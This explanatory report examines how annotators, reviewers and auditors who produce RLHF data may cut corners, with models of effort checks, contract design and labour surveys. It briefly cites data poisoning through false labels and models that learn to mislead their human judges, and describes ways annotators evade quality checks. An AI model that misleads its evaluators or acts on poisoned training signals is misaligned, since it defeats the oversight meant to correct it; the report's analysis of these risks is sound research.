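# Misaligned incentives and misconduct among the annotators, contractors and auditors who train and check AI

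## Who labels, reviews and audits AI, and what the rules ask of them

AI developers pay people to judge, and often to write, the material from which their models learn. These people, called annotators, label text or images, compare two answers from a chatbot, write ideal answers, or grade answers against a list of criteria. They often work through a data vendor, a company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor that recruits them and sells their work to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Other workers, called reviewers, check what annotators submit. Auditors are people or organizations, formally separate from the developer, that examine an AI system or a company's practices and report on them.

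Any of these people may gain by departing from the procedure they agreed to follow. An annotator can guess instead of reading, submit a chatbot's answer, work under a false identity or falsify labels. An auditor can be lenient with the client who pays the fee. Misconduct means a knowing breach of the prescribed procedure. Researchers, vendors and workers disagree about how common it is, how much it harms models and what would reduce it. These disagreements are hard to settle, partly because much of the work has no reference answers to check against.

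### The path of one preference label

A preference label records which of two model answers a person judged better. Developers use these labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

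Labeling starts with a contract between a developer and a vendor, who agree on instructions that Lambert describes as intricate, with many corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

The vendor then recruits the workers. At Mercor, an AI system interviews applicants, and according to the Turkish news site bianet, the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that one successful applicant then had to accept a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her own computer.

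For the labelling itself, the chip maker NVIDIA has published an unusually complete rulebook. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and code to people who had worked as software engineers. The annotator reads a conversation that ends in two candidate replies from different models. If the prompt contains real personal data, asks for medical or legal advice or falls under one of several other exclusions, the annotator flags it and moves on. Otherwise the annotator:

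- scores each reply on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness;
- writes 50 to 250 words in defence of each helpfulness score;
- places the pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), which has no zero and so no option for a tie;
- gives a reason for that choice in 10 to 50 words.

Annotators may use a search engine to check facts. They may not copy anything from a chatbot.

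Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA dropped every pair that anyone had marked as having no valid reply. For each remaining pair, it kept the three closest labels, discarded the pair if those three still differed too much, and otherwise averaged them. On other projects, a human reviewer does part of this filtering. For example, the tasks that 凤凰网's interviewee wrote at Mercor went to other workers for a further check.

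What survives is a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The developer now fits the reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect these numbers with human choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In words, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores. In symbols:

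$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)).

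Under this formula, a label pulls on the gap with a force equal to one minus the probability the reward model had already given to that choice. The fitting doesn't distinguish a false label from a true one that the model didn't expect. If the model favours the better answer by a gap of two, an honest label pulls with a force of 0.12, and a false one pulls the other way with a force of 0.88, more than seven times as hard.

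In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its behavior at the start of this step. The chatbot therefore learns to give answers that the reward model predicts people will approve of. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward model approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes.

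### From comparisons to expert work

Comparing answers is now only part of annotators' work. Lambert reports that models write most of the example answers that people once wrote for training, though the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. These developers also pay people to work on tasks near the limit of what models can do. A computer can check whether code runs, but it has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write tests for such work.

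Some of the workers 凤凰网 interviewed wrote rubrics, checklists of what a good answer must contain, and others graded the rubrics. Some wrote a "golden output", the ideal answer to a task, or wrote out the reasoning behind it step by step. Others wrote "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, a school social worker in Florida describes a Mercor project with hundreds of contractors. Her team of 40 writes instructions based on fictional cases, a second team reviews the AI's responses, and a third adds information.

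Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of roughly $130 each per day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). By June 2026, Mercor's gross revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, bianet reports. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

Pay for this work varies widely. Mercor puts its own average at $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally and $12 to $25 for simple tasks, according to figures collected in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. On 4 December 2026, a job-listing site counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $300 an hour at the best-paying vendor and $24 at the worst. Civil rights attorneys can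 get offers of $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

At the low end of the pay range, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a payment of one cent per comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A worker who spent ten seconds on each comparison would earn $3.60 an hour, and one who took the time to read both answers properly would earn much less.

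### Four causes of a discordant label

Two annotators give opposite labels to the same pair. The record looks the same whatever the reason, and there are at least four.

When two annotators give different labels, they may honestly disagree. One may value brevity and the other detail, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable annotators can differ without either being at fault. One of them may also have made an honest mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to hover between the viewer and the object, because from there it looked like a grasp. The paper also cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

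Low effort is harder to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who takes care on some items and labels the rest by coin toss. If 90% of careful annotators would choose answer A on a given pair, an annotator who takes care half the time will choose A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. A fully careful annotator has the same probability of choosing A on a pair that splits opinion 70 to 30, so a single pair is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

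Careless work, such as skimming when tired, is misconduct only if the annotator knows it breaks the rules. An annotator who knows that a full reading is required, skips it and bills for it anyway has committed misconduct. Misconduct can still produce labels that look good, since a label copied from a good chatbot may agree with the majority more often than the annotator's own judgement would. Some false reports are strategic rather than lazy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that Bradley-Terry fitting can give people a reason to make them where preferences differ.

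The best-known figures on how much disagreement to expect from conscientious labellers come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It screened candidates on four things: whether they flagged the same sensitive material as its researchers, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts, and which topics or groups they felt able to judge. It set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on each of the first two and 6 out of 7 for the writing, so a labeller could differ from the researchers on one comparison in four and still pass.

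After training, and with a shared chat room for questions, these labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Random answers to two-way choices would agree half the time. Expertise did not remove the disagreement, as researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with each other 73% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI did not screen reached 77.3%. Agreement is a poor measure of care because people can agree by taking the same shortcut as well as by applying the same standard.

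OpenAI told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could have labelled the same pair of responses in opposite ways at the two stages.

Other projects report very different levels of agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment with Scale AI's labellers, reports that the researchers matched the labellers' choices only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would have given 25%. NVIDIA reports agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues credit that partly to having removed outlying labels and contested pairs beforehand, which removes honest disagreement along with careless work. Liu and colleagues write that preference noise exceeds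 20% in many datasets, and all four causes may contribute to that figure.

### What each party gains and cannot see

| Party | Gains | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Pay by the task or the hour, and access to the next project | Who the client is and what the label is for |
| Reviewer | Pay for getting through submissions | How the annotator arrived at the answer |
| Data vendor | Revenue from each delivery, and a renewed contract | What annotators do away from the monitored screen |
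| Developer | A better model for the money | How much care went into any one label |
| Auditor | A fee, and perhaps the next engagement | Whatever the developer keeps back |

The developer faces what economists call moral hazard, because workers may put in less effort than it paid for when it cannot see that effort. Liu and colleagues argue that waiting to see whether the model improves helps little, because the model's performance reflects thousands of people's labels, becomes known late and is noisy.

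Vendors monitor annotators more closely than developers can. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly to stop annotators from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them doing this. But vendors are also sellers, with their own interest in what developers find out. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly delivering what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

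The vendor can also shape labels without anyone cheating. In NVIDIA's data, Scale AI's annotators tended to strongly prefer one response, while Translated's tended to rate the two as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train their annotators differently, though easier prompts might also explain the gap.

Auditors have even less access. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot measure whether a model behaves as the instructions given to annotators specified, because companies keep their RLHF work closed. Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF so that auditors can check it.

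### How Casper and colleagues classed the failures

Casper and colleagues sort problems with human feedback into four groups and mark each problem as tractable or fundamental. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that no longer counts as RLHF, but they concede that the distinction is not sharp.

Under misaligned humans, they list unrepresentative hiring, harmful opinions and poisoning, which means deliberately submitting false labels or examples to change how a model behaves. They call all three tractable. Among the difficulties of oversight, they call careless mistakes and a restricted view of the evidence tractable. The fundamental ones, in their view, are tasks too hard for people to judge and models that learn to mislead their judges. On data quality, they think developers can correct a skewed sample but cannot escape the trade-off between cost and quality.

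The last group concerns the form of the feedback, which again involves a fundamental trade-off between richness and efficiency. Suppose evaluators always give one kind of answer a score of 1. They give another kind a 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the rest and give it a 0. Comparisons will favour the first kind, which wins 60% of the time, although the second averages 4.

The paper classifies all forms of misconduct as tractable problems. The fundamental problems would remain even if every annotator were diligent and honest. This classification was a judgement, not a finding, and the paper says it was unclear whether poisoning attacks were feasible. It also counts cutting corners for per-item pay and handing the work to a chatbot as simple mistakes, along with fading attention. Because the scheme sorts bad labels by where they arise, it does not show whether an annotator knowingly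 gave a bad label. The paper treats ordinary disagreement separately, as a limitation of reward models, and argues that agreement rates of 63% to 77% show that one scoring function cannot represent a diverse society.

There are four main views of annotator misconduct based on these facts, each with a different recommendation. In the first, bad labels are a problem of monitoring and pay that better checks and contracts can solve. In the second, working conditions cause the misconduct, so tighter surveillance may make it worse. In the third, some annotators are attackers, so developers need security as well as incentives. In the fourth, AI should replace most human labelling. This report covers auditors after these four views because the problem with auditors is more about who pays for the audit than about hidden effort.

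## The view that bad labels are a problem of monitoring and pay

On this view, annotators cut corners because of moral hazard, and the remedy is to measure care well enough to pay for it. Liu and colleagues, three academics and a researcher at Meta, work out the mathematics of this view in detail. They expect annotators who are tired or find the task too hard to start guessing when nobody checks, but they don't assume that annotators mean to do bad work. They ask how many checks a company needs and how it should base pay on the results.

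### The bargain between company and annotator

In their coin-toss model, η is the share of items that the annotator labels with care, and the company never observes it. The annotator cares about pay, *w*, and effort:

$$U_{\text{annotator}} = G(w) - E(\eta)$$

Here *G* is the value of money to the annotator and *E* is the cost of effort, which climbs more steeply as η approaches 1. Each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. That makes the annotator risk-averse: they would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150. The company cares about the value of the data, μ(η), and what it pays:

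$$U_{\text{company}} = \mu(\eta) - w$$

A contract is a rule that sets the annotator's payment based on the results of *n* checks. The participation constraint requires that the annotator expect a utility of at least *U*₀, which is what they would get by declining the contract. Under the incentive constraint, the annotator chooses the η that is best for them given the contract, so the company gets only as much care as the contract makes worthwhile.

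If the company could see the annotator's level of care, η, it could demand a particular level and pay a flat fee just large enough for the annotator to accept, *G*⁻¹(*E*(η) + *U*₀). The best level to demand, η\*, maximizes μ(η) minus that fee. The fee is flat because a risk-averse annotator would want extra money to accept uncertain pay, and the company would gain nothing from the uncertainty.

In practice the company sees only check results, and a flat fee would give the annotator no reason to take care. Pay therefore has to vary with the results, which depend partly on luck, and the annotator wants compensation for that risk, so the attainable contract falls short of the ideal one. Liu and colleagues show that the gap is proportional to the variance of the pay. If annotators didn't mind risk, only average pay would matter to them, and a single check with high enough stakes would close the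 gap.

### Two ways to measure care

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Say that a careful annotator would choose answer A with probability *p*, and the expert with probability *p*ₑ. An annotator who tosses a coin matches the expert half the time. A careful one matches when both choose A or both choose B, which has probability *pp*ₑ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*ₑ). Mixing the two cases in the proportions 1 − η and η, and averaging over pairs, gives

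$$P(\text{matches expert}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

The number c̄ measures how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 1 if all careful people would give the same answer to every pair, and 0 if every pair splits opinion evenly, in which case comparing labels with an expert's reveals nothing about effort. If careful people and experts both split 72 to 28 on every pair, c̄ is about 0.2.

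Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency check instead. The company slips some pairs into the queue twice and counts how often the annotator's two labels match. On items where the annotator guesses, they match half the time. On items where the annotator takes care, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. Together:

$$P(\text{matches own label}) = \eta\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

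This is the expert formula with 1 − δ in place of c̄. Its appeal is that it does not penalize an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes, since it compares their answer only with their own earlier one.

To see what this means in practice, take a company that wants to tell an annotator with η = 0.80 from one with η = 0.95, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. If the two annotators match at rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the number of checks it needs is roughly

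$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

If δ = 0.1, the weaker annotator repeats 86.0% of their labels and the better one repeats 92.75%, so about 220 repeated items are enough to tell them apart. If the company uses an expert check instead, with c̄ = 0.2, the match rates are 58.0% and 59.5%, and it needs about 11,700 expert labels for each annotator to tell them apart.

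Liu and colleagues' own estimate for expert checking is much lower, at 100 to 500 items per annotator on three datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), but it is for an easier comparison. Their good annotator is careful on every item. Their inspector knows exactly how opinion splits on each pair and makes perfect use of it, so the figure is a minimum, and real inspectors would probably need far more items. Liu and colleagues also aim only to bring the sum of the two error rates down to what they call a reasonable level. On a fourth dataset, Skywork, where one answer is usually clearly better, far fewer items would be enough.

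Liu and colleagues consider even the low end of the range expensive. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs a week, and a company that could afford to have experts redo a few hundred of those could hire the experts as annotators instead. It would then need a way to check the experts. The range is also rough, because Liu and colleagues had to estimate how opinion splits, using a reward model for PKU-SafeRLHF and quality scores from GPT-4 for UltraFeedback.

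The company also pays for each repeated label, and 220 of them would take up more than a fifth of that annotator's week. The model doesn't include the cost of checking in the company's utility.

### Bonuses against proportional pay

Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator's matches reach a pass mark. A linear contract pays the same extra amount for every match. As the number of checks grows, the gap between each contract and the ideal shrinks at these rates:

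$$\text{binary: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \qquad\quad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n} \qquad\quad I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^{*2}}$$

In these formulas, *c* stands for c̄ or 1 − δ, depending on the check, and *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about η. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 makes the linear gap 100 times smaller but the binary gap only about 14 times smaller. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the linear rate. The quality of the check matters too, since one repeated item carries about 73 times as much information as one expert label with the values in the worked example and η\* = 0.95.

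The bonus scheme does worse because the annotator can respond to the pass mark. In an example with δ still at 0.1, the mark is 90.5% matches, the rate expected from someone with η = 0.90. With 200 repeated items, an annotator who slackens, lowering η from 0.95 to 0.94, reduces their chance of the bonus from about 91% to 86%, which may be enough to deter them. With 2,000 items, the same slackening lowers the chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The annotator then has little reason not to keep reducing their effort until they are just above the mark.

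Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, show that this drift occurs, with the same slow rate, across a broad class of statistical tests, not just counting matches. The class includes tests built on golden questions, which are tasks with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. A company can respond by raising the pass mark close to the level of care it wants. But then annotators who take that much care will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to pay them for the risk.

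A linear contract has no threshold for the annotator to drift towards, and any carelessness lowers the annotator's pay. In Liu and colleagues' numerical example, the ideal annotator is careful on 94% of items. With 100 repeated items, linear pay leaves the company about 0.04% short of its ideal payoff, so the problem would be nearly solved if the model's assumptions held.

The convergence rates leave out a practical difficulty. In the same example, the careful annotator earns about 0.17 in the model's units. To make 94% care worth choosing, the contract has to reward matches so steeply that someone who tossed a coin on every item would owe the company about 0.21. The simulations allow negative pay, but a vendor would struggle to collect money from an annotator, though it can withhold a payment or drop them from a project. A bonus scheme with plenty of checks mostly avoids this problem, because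 the bonus only needs to slightly more than compensate for the effort, and annotators who fail can receive roughly nothing. That may be a better reason for companies to use bonuses than simplicity, the reason economists usually give.

Both contracts also require the company to know a good deal about its annotators, including how they value money and how burdensome they find effort. In both, the developer pays the annotators, but in practice a vendor between them usually chooses the pay rule and sees the check results first.

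### How often careful people agree with themselves

The case for repeated items depends heavily on δ. Liu and colleagues set it at 0.02 in their main example, which means a careful annotator repeats 99% of their labels, and they test values up to 0.20. Recent measurements suggest δ can be much higher.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If all ten were fully careful both times, δ was 0.64. It may be lower for a forced choice, because these people could also answer "about the same", and moving to that answer counted as a change. Some of them may also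 have been careless, but the ten would have to have been very careless to bring δ down to 0.02.

A second small test supports this. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the top score to hidden pairs of identical texts 46 times out of 48, so they were clearly paying attention. Yet they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases. The reported averages imply that every change was by a single point, which is why the study counts this as high stability. But in a two-way choice with no ties, a one-point change near the middle of the scale can flip the label.

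The assumed value for expert checks was probably too gloomy. The labellers whom OpenAI hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If one of them stands in for the expert, that implies a c̄ of at least 0.45. Putting the measured values next to the assumed ones changes the comparison:

| Check | Assumption | Matches at η = 0.80 | Matches at η = 0.95 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
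| Repeated item | δ = 0.1 | 86.0% | 92.8% | about 220 |
| Repeated item | δ = 0.64 | 64.4% | 67.1% | about 3,300 |
| Expert label | c̄ = 0.2 | 58.0% | 59.5% | about 11,700 |
| Expert label | c̄ = 0.45 | 68.0% | 71.4% | about 2,000 |

By Liu and colleagues' rule, repeats beat experts only when 1 − δ is larger than c̄. The measured values give 0.36 for 1 − δ and 0.45 for c̄, so experts do better in this comparison. These numbers come from different tasks, and one is based on ten people, so they don't show that experts are better in general. A company would have to measure both on its own data before choosing.

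δ is hard to measure because the match rate depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A match rate of 68% fits annotators who are always careful but often change their minds just as well as it fits annotators who rarely change their minds (δ = 0.1) but toss a coin on 60% of items. If the annotators were careful and the company assumed the lower δ, it would wrongly accuse them of guessing on most items. To measure δ correctly, the company needs annotators it already knows are careful, but identifying those annotators is the problem it was trying to solve.

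Suppose careful annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair. This could mean that 70% of people would always choose A and the rest would always choose B, in which case each person repeats their own label every time and δ is 0. Or each person might choose A 70% of the time, in which case two labels from the same person match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and δ is 0.84. Liu and colleagues' argument depends on something close to the first case. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their minds more often when their preferences were slight, which suggests that the second is at least partly true. If so, δ gets worse as pairs get closer, even though self-consistency checks were supposed to have their biggest advantage over experts on close pairs.

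### Ways to pass without taking care

In the model, bad work is always random, but many real shortcuts are not. For example, an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer matches their own earlier labels perfectly, with no effort.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a milder version of this in software. They tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement but clearly favoured answers in one position. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing would expose an annotator who always clicks left, but not one who always picks the longer answer.

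An annotator can also raise their match rate by recognising a repeated pair and giving the same answer again. In the worked example, an annotator with η = 0.80 needs to recognise only about half of the repeats to reach the match rate of one with η = 0.95. Long gaps between showings would make repeats harder to recognise, but they also give honest annotators more time to change their minds.

The most worrying shortcut is probably using a chatbot. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it judge the same 50 pairs ten times each, with temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. Its verdicts on a pair differed between runs 6.4% of the time. An annotator who submitted those verdicts would match themselves on 93.6% of repeats, slightly more than the 92.75% expected from the careful annotator in the worked example.

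*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two smaller OpenAI models changed their verdicts 13% to 14% of the time at a temperature setting of 1, and 3% to 8% at zero. At the higher temperature, an annotator who used a chatbot would look more like the annotator with η = 0.80. Swapping the order of the answers might not reveal the chatbot either, since several of the models that Norman and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no preference for either position. To catch this kind of misconduct, a company needs evidence about how the annotator worked, such as data from the tracking software that Mercor requires.

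### One number for effort

The model also uses a single η for each annotator across all pairs, but real annotators can skim the easy pairs and struggle with the hard ones, or slow down when they suspect they are being checked.

In their golden-questions paper, Liu and colleagues model effort differently. They multiply the gap in quality between two answers by a number between 0 and 1, which is lower for less careful people, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. When the gap is 6, a fully careful annotator picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, and one at half effort picks it 95% of the time. The coin-tossing model would predict 75% for the half-effort annotator. If Liu and colleagues' model is closer to the truth, half-hearted work does little damage on easy pairs and mostly affects middling and close ones. On the closest pairs, honest people disagree with experts and with themselves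 anyway.

Liu and colleagues present their results as a benchmark for two-way preference labels, not as a theory of all annotation. They suggest that other formats could use a different consistency score. That seems workable for ratings and rankings. It seems harder to apply to much of what vendors now sell, such as rubrics, because someone who has spent a day writing one can't write it again as if for the first time.

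Another objection is that inconsistency often has little to do with effort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference for a label to record. In PRISM, a public dataset, they found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the content gave people no real basis for a preference in 25 of the 44 cases, and that people had constructed a preference on the spot in 14 more. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task or failure to read.

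That sorting relied on the researchers' reading of each case, and a bored annotator might well score "Hello" at random too. Their better evidence against laziness as the main cause is that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. They also point out that an annotator who misreads "helpful" in the instructions as "informative" can apply that misreading every time and get a perfect score on a self-consistency check.

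Paying for consistency can also change the content of the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, to compare annotators who scored similar prompts alike with those who didn't. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has yet shown whether a model trained on the filtered labels would be better, but a company that dropped its least consistent annotators to get rid of guessing could unintentionally adopt a stricter standard of harm.

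## The view that working conditions cause the misconduct

In Liu and colleagues' model, the cost of careful work is a characteristic of the annotator. Labour researchers, unions and many annotators argue that companies largely set that cost. If a task needs ten minutes and the vendor pays for five, an annotator who does it properly works five minutes unpaid. Vendors raise the cost further when they change the rules without notice and drop people without explanation. On this view, tighter surveillance puts more pressure on annotators whose working conditions already push them towards shortcuts.

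### A survey of 160 American data workers

The most detailed figures are in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union, the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the US and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

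| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| get paid when there are no tasks | 30% |
| get no pay for training | 26% |
| get no pay for tests that qualify them for work | 53% |
| find the standards for keeping their job completely clear | 14% |
| have had a suspension | 31% |

These percentages describe only the respondents. The organizers piloted the survey with union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to see it and answer. The sponsors are also campaigning. In its press release *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union calls on data workers to join its fight.

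One of the report's headline figures is that 87% regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that includes 37% who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Only 46% said it happens several times a week or more.

Other researchers have recruited more widely. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, Ter Hoeven and her team offered a short survey as a paid task on several European platforms and got more than 5,000 responses. That method reaches people with no link to a union, though some may rush the survey as they would any other small paid task.

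### Time limits and withheld pay

In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, someone who spent ten minutes on the video would effectively earn $7 an hour.

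A former worker on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, said that on some projects tasks expired after an hour, and workers who hadn't finished by then were paid nothing. An annotator who is still unsure after 55 minutes can submit a guess and get paid, or keep checking and risk losing the whole hour's pay. On another project, workers had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't.

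Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints Varsha Bansal's interviews for the Guardian with ten current and former GlobalLogic employees who rated Google's AI. One said her time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. If so, rushed ratings would mislead Google about how good its products are but wouldn't necessarily make them worse.

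The rules allow some of this careless work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that in 2023 people rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had only three minutes per answer. Under Google's guidelines, they didn't have to check facts rigorously. A rater who skimmed an answer under those guidelines may have produced a bad label, but that wasn't misconduct.

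Time pressure can also lead to clear breaches. 凤凰网 describes a retail specialist who wrote tasks for Mercor that were meant to stump AI models. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the tracking software, asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her request so that they would fail, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

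A television writer on the same platform instead turned the tracker off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the allotted time. The tracker logged his work to the second, and Mercor could deduct time it classed as unproductive. Vendors say such software catches chatbot use and is necessary to record hours accurately.

The writer's unpaid work makes his tasks look quicker than they are, so the vendor sees no reason in its records to extend the time limit. The unpaid work may also make him look dishonest, because reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very fast completion as one sign of chatbot use, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

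AI companies help set these limits. Chandhiramowuli, in *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, describes how these companies press for shorter handling times at the start of a project, while vendors try to resist without endangering the contract. A manager in India told her that six seconds was the industry standard for drawing a box around an object. Vendors often can't push back very hard because they depend on individual clients for much of their income. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that a single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue.

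### Unclear rules and unexplained suspensions

Annotators who don't know what counts as good work may start to aim for whatever a reviewer will accept. A business specialist at Outlier said that someone without business expertise had marked down their answer. Instead of handling a proper appeal, managers often told people to raise their average by submitting more good work. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed met to reach a consensus, but one rater said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. The developer would then see two matching labels that record only one person's judgement.

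Annotators who lack the time or knowledge to do a task well can honestly skip it. More than 60% of respondents in the American survey said that they sometimes skip or escalate tasks because the time is too short. But in December 2024, Google stopped letting contractors on Gemini skip prompts that were outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A rating made this way is partly uninformed even when the rater adds the note, and without the note a guess looks like an expert judgement.

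Managers sometimes recommend using a chatbot. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. Raters on that project who did so were following instructions, whereas Mercor treats chatbot use as grounds for immediate removal.

Suspensions can be just as hard to predict. Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months, supposedly for breaking community guidelines, and got what looked like an automated reply from support. A manager eventually restored the account, which led the worker to suspect that software had flagged it by mistake. Suspensions that affect careful and careless workers alike make earnings less certain without encouraging careful work.

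### Work that can end at any time

For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four people who had worked for Uber's AI training business. They said it paid more than their earlier AI training jobs. Uber told two of them to expect 20 to 40 hours a week, but some contractors got none. Uber recruited one man at $150 an hour but never gave him any work, and another contractor was dismissed after about a week in an email that gave no reason. Uber and Google didn't respond to requests for comment.

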